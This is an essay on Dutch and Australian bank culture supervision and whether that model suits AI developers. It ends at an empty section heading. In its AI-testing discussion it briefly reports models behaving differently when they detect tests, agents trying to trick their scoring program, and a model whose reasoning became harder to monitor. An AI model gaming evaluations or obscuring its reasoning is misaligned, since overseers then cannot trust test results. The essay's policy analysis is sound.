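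Companies expect lighter oversight if they cooperate, which Wills counts as an advantage of supervision, but this expectation also discourages them from disputing findings they think are wrong. American examiners often issue a "matter requiring attention", a written notice that a bank must correct a problem. The notice carries no immediate penalty, but examiners can lower the bank's rating or take formal action if the problem persists. The American Action Forum, a think tank, complains that such notices "often operate as de facto mandates". Banks can comment on a proposed regulation before it takes effect, but not on a demand that an examiner makes in private.

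In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, defends this discretion. He thinks that American statutes and established legal doctrine amply justify it, and that bank regulation cannot work without it because nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure directly. Regulators instead set requirements for things they can observe, such as capital, and banks find ways round them. Under an early set of international rules, banks needed no capital to back a credit line of up to a year, so many offered lines that lasted just under a year. They complied while taking more risk than regulators had intended, and only someone with access to the banks could see this.

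Tarullo adds that secrecy protects lenient supervisors more than harsh ones. A bank that thinks an examiner has gone too far can complain to the examiner's superiors or to a friendly member of Congress, but the public cannot know when an examiner has overlooked something. But he says supervisors should judge whether a bank's governance works, not prescribe its design. By that standard, DNB could object when a board ignores a risk, but not when its members always sit in the same places.

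An AI developer could contest a culture finding more easily if the supervisor had to tie it to an event. The developer cannot disprove a finding that its staff are complacent, but if the finding is that engineers who saw unexplained network traffic had nobody to report it to, it can disprove this by naming the person who takes such reports. A test of a model's hacking ability is even easier to dispute, because the developer can run it again.

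The objection is stronger in the United States than in the Netherlands. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing Federal Trade Commission commissioners without cause. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to nearly all independent regulators, though perhaps not the Federal Reserve. The president could then probably dismiss the head of an American AI supervisor at will, and "culture" is vague enough to be a pretext for punishing a company over its politics.

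### Silicon Valley Bank

Sceptics also argue that examiners who concentrate on how a firm is run can miss what is about to make it fail. Silicon Valley Bank had quadrupled in size in a few years, mainly by serving start-ups and technology companies. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with roughly 45% across the industry. It had invested much of the money in long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. American rules allowed a bank of its size to leave such losses out of its regulatory capital unless it sold the bonds, so its capital ratios looked healthy. It reported equity of $15 billion, but its equity at market prices was minus $3 billion.

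On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

The Federal Reserve later released many of its supervisory records. Tarullo concludes from them that its examiners looked almost exclusively at the bank's process for managing liquidity risk (the danger of running out of cash) rather than at its actual liquidity. The bank failed its own liquidity stress test in July 2022, but the examiners took no action. They may have accepted the managers' explanation that the shortfall was merely "operational".

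Tarullo thinks examiners' concern for their careers helps explain such failures. Agency leaders keep adding priorities until examiners have a checklist. Examiners who work through it are safe from criticism, but they risk a rebuff if they pursue a danger that isn't on it. Supervisors told him that a bank failure always seemed unlikely and distant, but that ignoring their superiors' priorities would hurt their careers immediately. Some examiners also issue notices about minor faults to look busy, or insist on "best practice" when a bank's own method works just as well. Culture could easily become another item on the list. For example, a supervisor of AI developers that adopted the nuclear industry's traits of a good safety culture might end up with examiners ticking off each one.

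Examiners' time is also scarce. The combined assets of the five largest American bank holding companies grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022.

Silicon Valley Bank is a weaker argument against studying behaviour than it looks. Its examiners were reviewing procedures, not how executives made decisions, and one of the clearest warnings was about behaviour. When the bank's models gave unfavourable results for liquidity and interest rates, it changed the assumptions and carried on as before. Tarullo writes that a "redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine". An examiner trained in the Dutch method would have asked who approved the change and whether anyone objected. But calculating what the bonds were worth would also have revealed the danger, probably sooner.

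The same thing could happen at an AI developer if a model failed a safety test and the company made the test easier. A supervisor who looked only at the final score would see nothing wrong.

### What American regulators changed

Two of the three federal bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), cited the bank failures of 2023 as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. The third, the Federal Reserve, had already started to do so. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said in a Federal Reserve (2025) press release that the new approach was "not about narrowing our focus—it is about sharpening it". Fortune (2025) described the change as part of a wider rollback of financial regulation under President Trump, who had made Bowman vice chair.

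| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, published in November | Federal Reserve's first statement of operating principles | Examiners put material financial risks ahead of procedures and documentation |
| November 2025 | Federal Reserve's revised ratings for large banks | A bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are "deficient" |
| April 2026 | Federal Reserve's updated principles | Examiners must show probable financial harm before they issue a notice on safety and soundness grounds |
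| August 2026, in force from 2 November | OCC and FDIC rule | An "unsafe or unsound practice" must be likely to cause material financial harm, or have already caused it |

*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) sets out the Federal Reserve's current approach. Examiners may issue a notice on safety and soundness grounds only if a fault has done significant harm to a bank's financial condition or, left alone, would create "a significant probability of significant harm". Formal enforcement requires both the probability and the harm to be "abnormal", meaning substantially higher still. Examiners can raise lesser faults only as observations that the bank is free to ignore. They may not give the quality of management more weight than other components in a bank's overall rating.

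Two of the details would make it harder to supervise culture. An examiner has to describe each fault so that a typical bank employee can tell what is wrong and what would be right, which is difficult when the fault is, for example, that directors are too polite to one another. Examiners must also withdraw a demand as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. APRA did wait at Commonwealth Bank, where it kept part of the capital add-on until it was satisfied that the changes were sustainable.

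Under the OCC and FDIC's rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, be likely to materially harm them or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) describes this as the term's first binding definition in regulation. The agencies had proposed a lower standard for notices, which examiners could issue if they could reasonably expect material harm in foreseeable conditions or if the bank had broken a banking law.

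The Financial Services Forum's *Forum Welcomes Federal Reserve’s Efforts to Improve Bank Supervision* expresses the approval of America's largest banks, which stand to face fewer demands. Opponents of the OCC and FDIC rule argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, and that a supervisor who waits until harm is likely will often act too late. The agencies replied that, in their experience, weak procedures had not been an early sign of trouble. Tarullo calls the exclusive focus on material financial risks "badly misguided", because capital requirements are based on the assumption that a bank lends competently and uses sound models. A badly run bank can therefore look safe on paper, as Silicon Valley Bank did. But he accepts that banks have some grounds to complain about examiners who insist on a particular procedure.

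Officials keep considerable discretion under the new approach. The OCC and FDIC refused to publish a list of generally accepted standards, leaving the question to examiners' judgement. Bowman has said that banks should still attend to material non-financial risks such as cybersecurity, according to Patomak's *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach*. The Federal Reserve also used its discretion to make the change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve released the April principles quietly and outside the legal process for regulations. Tarullo warns that agency leaders can use this route for "stealth deregulation". Critics who object to supervisors making demands of banks in private should arguably also object when supervisors make concessions that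 way.

### A similar test for AI developers

At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of a bank's material financial risk is a dangerous capability that a model has shown in tests and that its safeguards do not contain. A supervisor who followed the American banking approach would act on test results and treat worries about executives' behaviour as non-binding observations. This approach clearly suits a new authority with few experts, which should hire someone to test models rather than someone to observe meetings if it can afford only one.

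Copying the banking rule word for word would be a mistake, however, because a rule for AI would have to count harm to the public. The OCC and FDIC ask mainly whether a practice will harm the bank itself. An AI accident that hurt thousands of people might barely affect the finances of a company as large as Google. The two agencies faced a similar problem when they considered applying their definition to individual bankers. They dropped the idea partly because even serious misconduct by one person would rarely do material harm to a large bank.

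The word "likely" would also be a problem. Some commenters on the OCC and FDIC rule warned that it would stop examiners from addressing improbable but disastrous risks, which are the risks that lead people to propose supervising AI developers.

A supervisor can also look up the price of a bond, but cannot look up how dangerous a model is. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to trick the program that scored them. Because these measurements are so unreliable, how a developer's staff react to a bad or puzzling result matters more. A reasonable compromise would let a finding about culture justify more testing, but let officials delay a model only because of a test result or a specific breach.

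### The doubts of DNB's head of supervision

Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, has expressed some of the sceptics' doubts. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he says he is "a little bit careful to focus too much on the culture part". He is reluctant to assess top managers' personal styles or how they interact on a board, because a supervisor has to show a clear link to its prudential powers, which is difficult with such assessments. He will sometimes tell a chief executive privately what he thinks of how the board is run, but says that most of a supervisor's influence comes from formal powers.

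This is a striking position for the head of supervision at DNB, which sent psychologists into boardrooms. It does not mean that DNB has ended its examinations. Starling, which published his remarks, sells technology for assessing culture, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate his doubts.

Maijoor is still interested in behaviour but prefers to approach it through governance. If a chief executive is also the dominant shareholder, for example, staff may be afraid to speak up. That can affect how the bank operates, which brings it within DNB's remit. He has also seen executive boards that were supposed to decide as a group, although the small print gave some members more rights than others. A supervisor can prove such facts from documents before asking how they affect discussion. At an AI developer, officials could similarly first establish who has the authority to stop a launch, then ask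 whether anyone has ever used it.

Maijoor also remarks that people who come to finance from technology solve problems quickly but often rely on trial and error, which he considers unsuitable for many matters that regulated firms deal with. David Robinson made much the same complaint about OpenAI. Maijoor's remark is in effect a judgement about culture, which suggests that supervisors find it hard to avoid the subject even when they are wary of it.

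Maijoor says inquiries into bank failures typically find that officials acted too slowly, sometimes because they feared losing in court. But he has also seen junior supervisors take a very hard line on formalities, and he fears that telling staff to be bolder would encourage them to pursue the wrong problems.

### Approval and blame

A supervisor who examines a firm's culture and finds nothing wrong may share the blame if the firm later fails. Tarullo observes that the purpose of bank supervision is so broad that people can attribute almost any bank failure partly to supervisors. Adding culture would broaden that purpose further, since nearly every failure has something to do with how people behaved.

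Fear of blame could also make officials slow to change their minds. The economist Edward Kane argued that American supervisors in the 1980s delayed closing insolvent savings and loan associations because doing so would have made them look incompetent. An official who had praised an AI developer's culture might be just as reluctant to admit that it had deteriorated. Tarullo finds Kane's theory less convincing for banks in no obvious danger. Inspectors general now have to investigate costly bank failures and usually criticise the supervisors, which ought to make supervisors stricter.

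Supervisors who don't judge culture can also give false assurance. After the bank failures of 2023, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, warned that compliance with rules can give supervisors and the public "false comfort". Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratios gave such comfort, and an AI developer's safety test results can do the same.

Approval of a culture has no clear limits, unlike a test result, which applies to a particular model on a particular date and whose scope a reader can check. A developer would be tempted to quote the approval to customers, investors and courts long after the executives concerned had left. Keeping it confidential would discourage this but leave the public uninformed. Earlier approval need not stop a government from acting. California's attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and sued the company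 a year later. Still, an AI supervisor would do better to report specific faults and never certify a culture as healthy. It could borrow DNB's red and orange categories and leave out the green one, in which DNB confirms a firm's strengths.

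## Does culture supervision change how firms behave?

The sceptics' objections would matter less if examining a firm's culture reliably made the firm safer. Several studies link a bank's culture to the risks it takes, but no well-known study compares firms whose culture a supervisor examined with similar firms it left alone. The main evidence on whether the method works is DNB's review of its own examinations, interviews, and individual cases. Commonwealth Bank is the most encouraging case, but its new leaders and the extra capital it had at stake may also have contributed to its improvement.

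### DNB's review of its own work

DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (January 2023), written by two of its researchers, reviews what the central bank had found since 2015 at 19 banks, nine of them from other euro-area countries. Most of the examinations concerned boards, though some looked lower down, at sales teams, middle managers or risk and compliance staff. The researchers compared the results with those from 2010 to 2015 and concluded that things had improved but that much remained to be done.

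Boards discussed behaviour and culture more systematically than before, and some banks had set up departments to monitor them. Boards also prepared decisions more thoroughly, for example by getting information earlier or recording the opinions of risk and compliance staff. But many of the old problems remained.

| Finding | Share of the 19 banks |
|---|---|
| The bank had made deliberate efforts to improve decision-making | Most |
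| Employees saw senior managers as role models | About half |
| The quality of the board's decision-making was still a problem | Half |
| The bank did not involve risk and compliance staff enough | About half |
| The bank had too high an opinion of its own risk culture | Half |
| Directors felt little connection with one another | More than half |
| Senior managers handled disagreement badly | Almost a third |
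| People wanted quick results and treated problems as isolated | Most |

DNB calls the last of these habits the "action reflex". Managers rush to fix a fault without asking what caused it, so it comes back. At many of the banks, taking a problem to senior managers made employees look incompetent, so they waited too long to do it and the managers received reports that were too positive. At another bank, leaders said that risk management was important but paid attention only to commercial successes. Employees who had turned down risky business heard nothing from them and concluded that sales mattered more.

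DNB examined some banks several times and describes two of them. Leaders at both reflected little on their own conduct and blamed problems on outside causes. Bank A's leaders later worked to make it safer to speak up, but under heavy workloads they still acted before they understood a problem. Bank B began to look for root causes, and its board set a better example. But its managers still talked about tasks and rarely about how people worked together, and they planned changes in behaviour as if they were installing new software.

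DNB argues that the improvements show behaviour and culture can change. This is a fair conclusion, but the improvements do not show that DNB's examinations caused the change. DNB itself mentions other pressures on banks, including higher public expectations and interest from other supervisors. It also chose most of the banks because it was worried about them, and firms selected at a bad moment tend to look better later even if nobody intervenes, an effect known as regression to the mean.

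Differences between DNB's earlier and later findings could also reflect differences between the firms examined. The earlier examinations covered insurers, pension funds and trust offices as well as banks, and the later group includes many foreign banks. DNB accepts that it can compare organisations only to a limited extent, because it adapts each examination to the firm.

The review also measures success by DNB's own standards. It counts a board as improved if the board reflects more on its behaviour, but it contains no figures on whether such boards later lost less money or broke fewer rules. The people judging the banks worked for the organisation that had advised those banks, and had an interest in finding progress.

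The review also describes DNB's shortcomings. Banks under pressure tend to reach for a quick solution, and supervisors may make this "action reflex" worse by asking detailed questions and demanding particular measures. The review also found that giving a clear warning can conflict with having an open conversation, and can make a firm less willing to admit a risk. An examination could therefore leave a firm no better, or slightly worse. This is probably the most reliable part of the review, because DNB had no reason to exaggerate these problems.

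### What bankers told outside researchers

*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) provides a more independent view. Written by legal scholars and an organisational psychologist, it reports on interviews with 25 people, most lasting about an hour. The interviewees were DNB examiners, executives at firms DNB supervised, and lawyers, consultants and headhunters who advised such firms. DNB cooperated with the research but did not control its conclusions.

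The researchers invited many people and interviewed everyone who accepted, so the sample was not random. Several bankers declined, and one large bank refused after its board discussed the request. Some of those who declined may have had a bad experience with the examinations. The researchers noted that this would not mean the examinations had failed, since a bank can resent an examination that forced it to improve. They did not set out to measure the programme's effect, and concluded that the effect "remains unproven". They also doubted whether the method would work in larger banking systems, because its fairly warm reception might depend on Dutch business culture.

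Some interviewees described real changes. DNB persuaded one chief executive to leave, and he later thanked it because he had known he was wrong for the job but had seen no graceful way to leave. A board member at another firm was furious about DNB's report, yet the firm made the proposed changes within two years. But when DNB returned to a third firm, it found that little had changed and that people still resented the examination.

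Bankers disagreed about whether the exercise was useful. One found it useful to have a "mirror" held up to his leadership style, although he disliked some of what he saw. Another, asked whether he could imagine any programme of this kind working, said no. Others complained that examiners were too junior. One member of the banking community said older board members found it awkward to have a 32-year-old judge whether they were doing their job well.

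The interviews also give a reason to doubt that boards behave normally when DNB is watching. A consultant said his clients postponed sensitive subjects until DNB had gone. A bank's chief executive told Conley et al. that his colleagues had behaved strangely in front of DNB, and that his board settled its disagreements before the meeting in case the observers misread them. If boards often settle disagreements in advance, DNB's observers may mark them down for a lack of debate when the debate has already happened. However, two bankers thought it impossible to keep up an act for a whole meeting, and one of them said his board forgot the observers after five minutes.

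Conley and colleagues also found that many bankers feared DNB's culture examinations would influence its fit-and-proper tests, through which it can refuse to approve a director. DNB staff insisted there was no direct link, though a few admitted that concerns might reach colleagues through routine conversations. A lawyer who advised many boards had seen supervisory boards ask tougher questions since the programme began. The lawyer credited DNB for this, but thought much less would have changed without this fear.

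If the lawyer was right, the psychologists' findings may matter less than the threat to directors' careers. A government that copied the interviews and board observation but gave its supervisor no say over appointments might change firms' behaviour much less. But directors who fear for their careers are also less likely to be frank. Conley and colleagues thought trust might develop more easily if DNB could convince bankers that its culture supervision was separate from its decisions on appointments.

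Another adviser had seen two banks become more careful in the boardroom, but attributed this mainly to worry about public opinion. People who saw the same changes disagreed about their cause, and more interviews are unlikely to settle this. The same four researchers also published an account in Dutch in *To catch a frisbee* (Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues, 2018). It also rests on 25 interviews and should not count as a second study.

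### Scandals under supervision

Critics can point to Dutch banks that broke the law while DNB was running its programme. On 4 September 2018 ING, the largest Dutch bank, agreed to pay €775 million to settle a criminal case. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018), the settlement consisted of a €675 million fine and €100 million that ING had saved by employing too few compliance staff. Between 2010 and 2016, the bank had failed to stop customers from laundering hundreds of millions of euros through its accounts.

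*Onderzoek Houston* (2018), the statement of facts by the Openbaar Ministerie, the Dutch public prosecutor, describes how this happened. ING used software to flag suspicious payments, but capped the number of daily alerts so that its staff could keep up. For several types of suspicious activity, the software stopped looking after three alerts a day. One company received about €150 million in credit card payments through an ING account. The software raised 49 alerts about the company between 2010 and 2013, and staff dismissed all of them with almost no investigation.

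Much of the statement reads like one of DNB's culture examinations. The prosecutors found that ING lacked a culture of reporting problems upwards. Frontline employees knew about serious faults that rarely reached senior managers. When warnings did reach the top, including reports from DNB, managers often passed them back down without checking what happened next. Business managers, compliance staff and internal auditors each looked after their own part, and nobody felt responsible for the whole.

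DNB had warned ING repeatedly. In 2008 it formally instructed the bank to meet its duty to run sound operations, the duty on which DNB also bases its examinations of behaviour. In 2015 it imposed an order backed by financial penalties on ING's private banking unit, and in 2016 it reported further faults in payment monitoring. ING started several improvement programmes in these years, but the prosecutors concluded that the problems they found in 2016 were essentially the ones people inside and outside the bank had been pointing out since 2008.

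Outsiders cannot tell whether culture supervision failed at ING, because DNB keeps its examinations confidential. They don't know whether its psychologists ever studied ING's board or, if they did, what they advised. The measures known to have failed were conventional ones. A supporter of the Dutch method could cite ING as a reason to use it, since formal orders had not changed how people at the bank dealt with bad news. An opponent could reply that DNB had employed psychologists for about six years by then, and the country's largest bank was still ignoring its own staff.

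ABN AMRO, another large Dutch bank, agreed in April 2021 to pay €480 million over similar failings between 2014 and 2020. DNB's programme ran throughout that period, but again there is no public record of what its psychologists did at the bank.

Australia's record is easier to follow because APRA acts in public. In 2020 Westpac agreed to pay a A$1.3 billion penalty for breaking money-laundering rules. Most of the breaches happened before APRA published the Commonwealth Bank report in May 2018, so the report could not have prevented them. ANZ is a better test. In 2019 APRA gave ANZ, Westpac and National Australia Bank the same capital add-on. It has since removed the add-on for Westpac and National Australia Bank but doubled ANZ's.

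Three banks started with the same requirement and ended up in different positions, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on the bank. Comparing them doesn't show what would have happened without the add-ons. APRA also decides when a bank has improved enough, so how long an add-on lasts partly reflects how strict APRA is.

### The missing comparison group

A scandal at one supervised bank is weak evidence about whether culture supervision works in general. To judge that, a researcher would need to compare how often examined and unexamined firms get into trouble. Newspapers report scandals, but they rarely report that a bank avoided one because its board had become better at listening.

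Even complete figures could mislead if the supervisor chose to examine the riskiest firms. Suppose it examined 50 of the 300 firms it supervises, and five of those 50 and five of the other 250 later received large fines.

| | Firms | Later fined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Not examined | 250 | 5 | 2% |

The examined firms were fined five times as often, but this doesn't show that examinations do harm. Suppose the supervisor picked the 50 firms most likely to misbehave, and ten of them would have been fined without an examination. The examinations would then have halved the number of fined firms, from ten to five, and the table would look the same as if they had done harm. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with similar firms that weren't examined, and a supervisor that examines the worst firms first leaves few of those.

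The same problem affects the success stories. Commonwealth Bank carried out all the panel's recommendations, but any large bank that had just lost its chief executive and faced a money-laundering suit would probably have reformed to some extent. Without a similar bank that APRA did not investigate, nobody can calculate how much more reform the inquiry produced.

### Does a bank's culture predict trouble?

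Examining culture could make banks safer only if culture affects risk. The evidence on that link is better, because researchers can compare many banks at once. *Organisational culture and bank risk* (Suss, Bholat and colleagues, 2021), a Bank of England staff working paper, studied culture at British banks without asking anyone to describe it. The researchers thought employees in surveys and interviews might try to make a good impression, or might regard odd habits as normal because they knew nothing else.

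They instead used 20 indicators from six sources, most of which regulators already held. *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness* (2021), a blog post by the researchers, explains their choices. Banks scored badly for attention to detail if they sent the Bank of England data that was late or full of errors, and for treatment of customers if many complaints against them were upheld. Other indicators covered internal fraud, reports from whistleblowers, the mix of ages and genders among senior staff, and attitudes to risk. The researchers scaled each indicator from 0 to 1 and took a simple average for each of 150 banks and building societies.

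They then tested whether the score predicted a bank's distance from insolvency two years later. They measured this with the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a bank's return on assets would have to fall to wipe out its equity:

z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

For example, a bank might earn 1% on its assets and have equity worth 7% of them. Its return would have to fall by eight percentage points before the equity was gone. If the return typically varies by half a point, the z-score is 16. A lower figure means the bank is closer to failure.

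Suss and colleagues found that an improvement of one standard deviation in the culture score was associated with a 25% reduction in risk. Banks two standard deviations below the average had a 50% higher risk of failure, which would raise a 1% chance of failing to 1.5%. The researchers controlled for differences in size and balance sheets. Risky banks might also attract reckless people, in which case risk would shape culture. To check for this, the researchers used two further statistical methods, one of which compared otherwise similar banks, and concluded that culture probably does affect risk.

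This is the strongest study of its kind that uses supervisors' own data, but two of its indicators come close to measuring risk itself, so they may account for part of the link. One was whether supervisors had given the bank a capital add-on, and the other was how risky its assets were compared with those of its peers. The score also mixes very different things, as late returns may be a sign of careless managers or of an old computer system.

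In *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila (2023) found similar links by a different method, using data on individual loans to companies and households. Banks with aggressively competitive cultures approved more applications, lent to weaker borrowers and attached fewer conditions, and they later lost more money on those loans. Banks whose culture stressed control and safety did the opposite. The researchers found that differences in business model did not explain the results.

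*Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, from a project at Macquarie University in Australia, describes a survey of 113 business units at three large banks. In 95% of the units, colleagues agreed about whether the risk culture was good or bad, which suggests that the survey measured something real. A good risk culture, combined with sound procedures, was associated with better behaviour towards risk. But scores varied within each bank, so a supervisor who studies only the board, as DNB usually does, could miss a unit with a much worse culture than the rest.

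Together these studies make it likely that culture affects how much risk a bank takes, but they do not show that officials can improve that culture. The British figures are discouraging. According to O'Connor, in *Efficacy of staff surveys for measuring culture questioned*, Suss and colleagues found no overall improvement in British banks' culture between 2014 and 2020, although regulators and the banks were paying a great deal of attention to it. However, British regulators did not use the Dutch method, and culture might have deteriorated if they had done nothing.

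Measuring culture through indirect indicators is cheaper than sending psychologists, and banks cannot easily influence a measurement they do not know about. The second advantage would not last. Suss and colleagues warn that once firms learn which figures a supervisor uses, they may improve those figures and neglect everything else, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a bank could start sending its data on time but still punish people who bring bad news.

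### The coin-toss experiment

The best-known experiment on banking culture, published in 2014 by Alain Cohn and colleagues, had a comparison group. It studied 128 employees of an international bank, who had an average of 11.5 years' experience. As Conley and colleagues describe it, each person tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, earning $20 for each win they reported. Individuals could cheat undetected, but the researchers could detect cheating in a group by checking whether it reported more wins than chance would explain.

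If the bank employees reported their coin tosses honestly, about half should be wins. Those who first answered questions about everyday matters, such as watching television, reported 51.6% wins, which is close enough to half to be chance. Those who first answered questions about their jobs at the bank reported 58.2%, which is too high to be chance. The difference is about two-thirds of a toss per person. People in other industries did not cheat more when reminded of their work.

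Because the researchers assigned the questions at random, they could be confident that the reminder had caused the difference. They blamed the business culture of banking, but Conley and colleagues note that thinking about a bank may instead have made people think about money, and so made them more selfish. The subjects also all worked for one bank. When Zoe Rahwan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, reminding them of their jobs did not make them significantly less honest. The original result may therefore have been specific to that bank or country, or partly due to chance.

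Neither experiment involved a supervisor. They are useful here mainly because they show that a striking result about "bankers" can quickly weaken when someone tests it on other banks. No one has run such a test of DNB's method.

### A study that could settle the question

A supervisor could run a proper test without refusing to examine any firm. DNB has never had enough staff to examine every firm at once, so some always have to wait. It could choose 60 firms of moderate risk and draw lots to decide which 12 to examine in each of the next five years. After two years, it could compare the 24 firms it had examined with the 36 still waiting. Because the order was random, the two groups should be similar in other ways. Medical researchers do this when a hospital system cannot introduce a new treatment everywhere at once.

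DNB would have to examine the most worrying firms immediately and leave them out of the draw. The results would then apply only to firms with moderate problems, but those are the firms that early examination is supposed to help most.

The supervisor would also need to publish its measures of success before the first examination. Otherwise it could look at dozens of figures afterwards and report only the few that had improved. It would need more than one measure, because any single measure can be misleading.

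| Outcome | Advantage | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to close serious audit findings | Banks already record it | Managers may close findings without solving the problem |
| Faults that return after managers have declared them fixed | Hard to disguise if auditors check again | Some auditors look harder than others |
| Late or inaccurate reports to the supervisor | The supervisor already has the data | The cause may be old computer systems |
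| Share of staff who feel safe reporting misconduct | Covers people below the board | Staff may give the answer their managers want |
| Fines and losses from misconduct | Matters most to the public | Rare, and often appears years later |

The number of problems employees report would be a poor measure by itself. If an examination makes people more willing to speak up, the number will rise, and the firm will seem to be getting worse.

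The people who collect the results should not know which firms DNB has examined. They should also not work for the team that carried out the examinations, which would avoid the main weakness of the 2023 review. DNB could keep its promise of confidentiality by publishing the totals without naming any firm.

Some firms in the study should receive an ordinary inspection of their risk management instead, at about the same cost, because any visit from the central bank may make directors more careful for a while. If firms improved just as much after an ordinary inspection, there would be little reason to employ psychologists.

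A study of only 60 firms could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose that 10% of firms would normally suffer a serious scandal over three years, and that examinations cut this to 5%. With 30 firms in each group, we would expect scandals at three of the unexamined firms and one or two of the examined ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measures that vary by degree, such as the time taken to close audit findings, would be more informative. Even then, a simple comparison of the two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. Several countries would have to combine their results to detect a modest effect.

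The study would also take years. Commonwealth Bank needed more than three years to carry out its panel's recommendations, so a comparison after 12 months might only measure what firms had promised to do. In the meantime, DNB could compare each firm it has already examined with an unexamined one that had a similar risk rating at the time. This would be better evidence than any DNB has published, but less reliable than choosing firms by lot, because supervisors may have picked a firm for reasons that do not appear in its rating.

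Nobody could run such a trial on frontier AI developers, because there are too few of them. A supervisor could randomly choose which teams to examine inside a large developer, since the Australian survey suggests that culture varies from one unit to another, but teams talk to each other and share the same executives. Governments would have to rely on evidence from banks to judge the effect of examining a company's leaders.

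## Can the Dutch method work where safe practice is not agreed?

Evidence from banks may not apply to AI developers, because bank supervisors already have a fair idea of what a safe bank looks like. They can calculate a bank's capital ratio and its traders' value at risk, an estimate of the loss that should be exceeded only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Nuclear engineers similarly estimate core damage frequency, the chance that a reactor's fuel will suffer serious damage in a given year. These figures can mislead, as Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratios did, but they give a firm and its supervisor a common measure to discuss.

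AI models have no such number, as even advocates of bank-style supervision concede. Developers run many separate tests, often of their own design. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, as better aligned than its predecessor, meaning that it behaves more as people intend. OpenAI based this claim on new tests that it had devised itself. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, had become harder to monitor. There is no agreed way to weigh the loss in monitoring against the gain in alignment.

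Experts also disagree about which dangers matter. In April 2025 OpenAI gave persuasion and deception a lower priority in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake. Another researcher, who asked not to be named, thought OpenAI could reasonably deal with these risks through its terms of service, and said they were hard to test for before release.

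### Judging how people decide

Supporters of the Dutch method could reply that examiners don't need to know the right answer, because they judge how people reached a decision. Bank boards' decisions rarely have a known right answer either. DNB prefers to trace strategic decisions rather than matters such as credit policy, which a bank can settle largely by calculation. It accepts that nobody can objectively establish whether a board's judgement was correct.

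DNB's examiners ask whether people understood their roles and whether the board's papers set out the alternatives and their drawbacks. They also check whether anyone dissented and whether risk staff were involved early. An examiner could ask the same questions at an AI developer, and could also find out whether bad test results reached the people who needed them.

Uncertainty may make these questions more useful. DNB cites research that people feel more pressure to agree when a situation is ambiguous and when they think their colleagues are highly competent. Both conditions apply when admired researchers discuss a puzzling test result. DNB also warns that groups tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows. At an AI developer, that member could be the one engineer who read the model's logs.

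Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make a similar argument about regulating AI in general. They think regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules, because many safety practices are still new. They would start with broad principles, for example that models should be safe and secure, and probably make the rules more specific over time. But they also assume regulators have limited expertise, which would make such judgements hard.

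### What good discussion cannot supply

DNB relies on research finding that a better process leads to better decisions, but this is only a tendency. A committee can listen to everyone and still be wrong, and a domineering chief executive may happen to be right. If nobody at a developer has thought of the test that would reveal a danger, an open discussion is unlikely to reveal the danger and may leave people more confident than before.

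DNB's examiners also knew more about the right answer than their supporters' reply suggests. The risks of holding shares are well known, so the examiners could fault the risk analysis of the small firm that bought banned shares. DNB also quotes a British regulator's report on Royal Bank of Scotland's takeover of ABN AMRO. The report's reviewers found that the board had followed formal procedures but had not analysed the risks to the bank's capital and liquidity in depth. They knew that a bank planning a takeover should examine both. An examiner who doesn't know which dangers matter at an AI developer can't tell whether a long discussion was thorough.

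A developer's own promises can partly substitute for this knowledge. DNB checks whether a firm's decisions fit its stated goals, and an examiner could similarly check whether a developer had followed its safety policy. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra's hacking abilities had reached the critical level in its policy. The company expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An examiner could confirm that the work had stopped without deciding whether OpenAI had set the threshold correctly. However, this check favours companies that promise little, and a company can rewrite its policy, as OpenAI did in 2025.

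Supervisors using the Dutch method could therefore discover that a developer was ignoring what its own staff knew, but they could not establish that the developer was safe, because everyone there might have overlooked the same danger.

### A hypothetical examination

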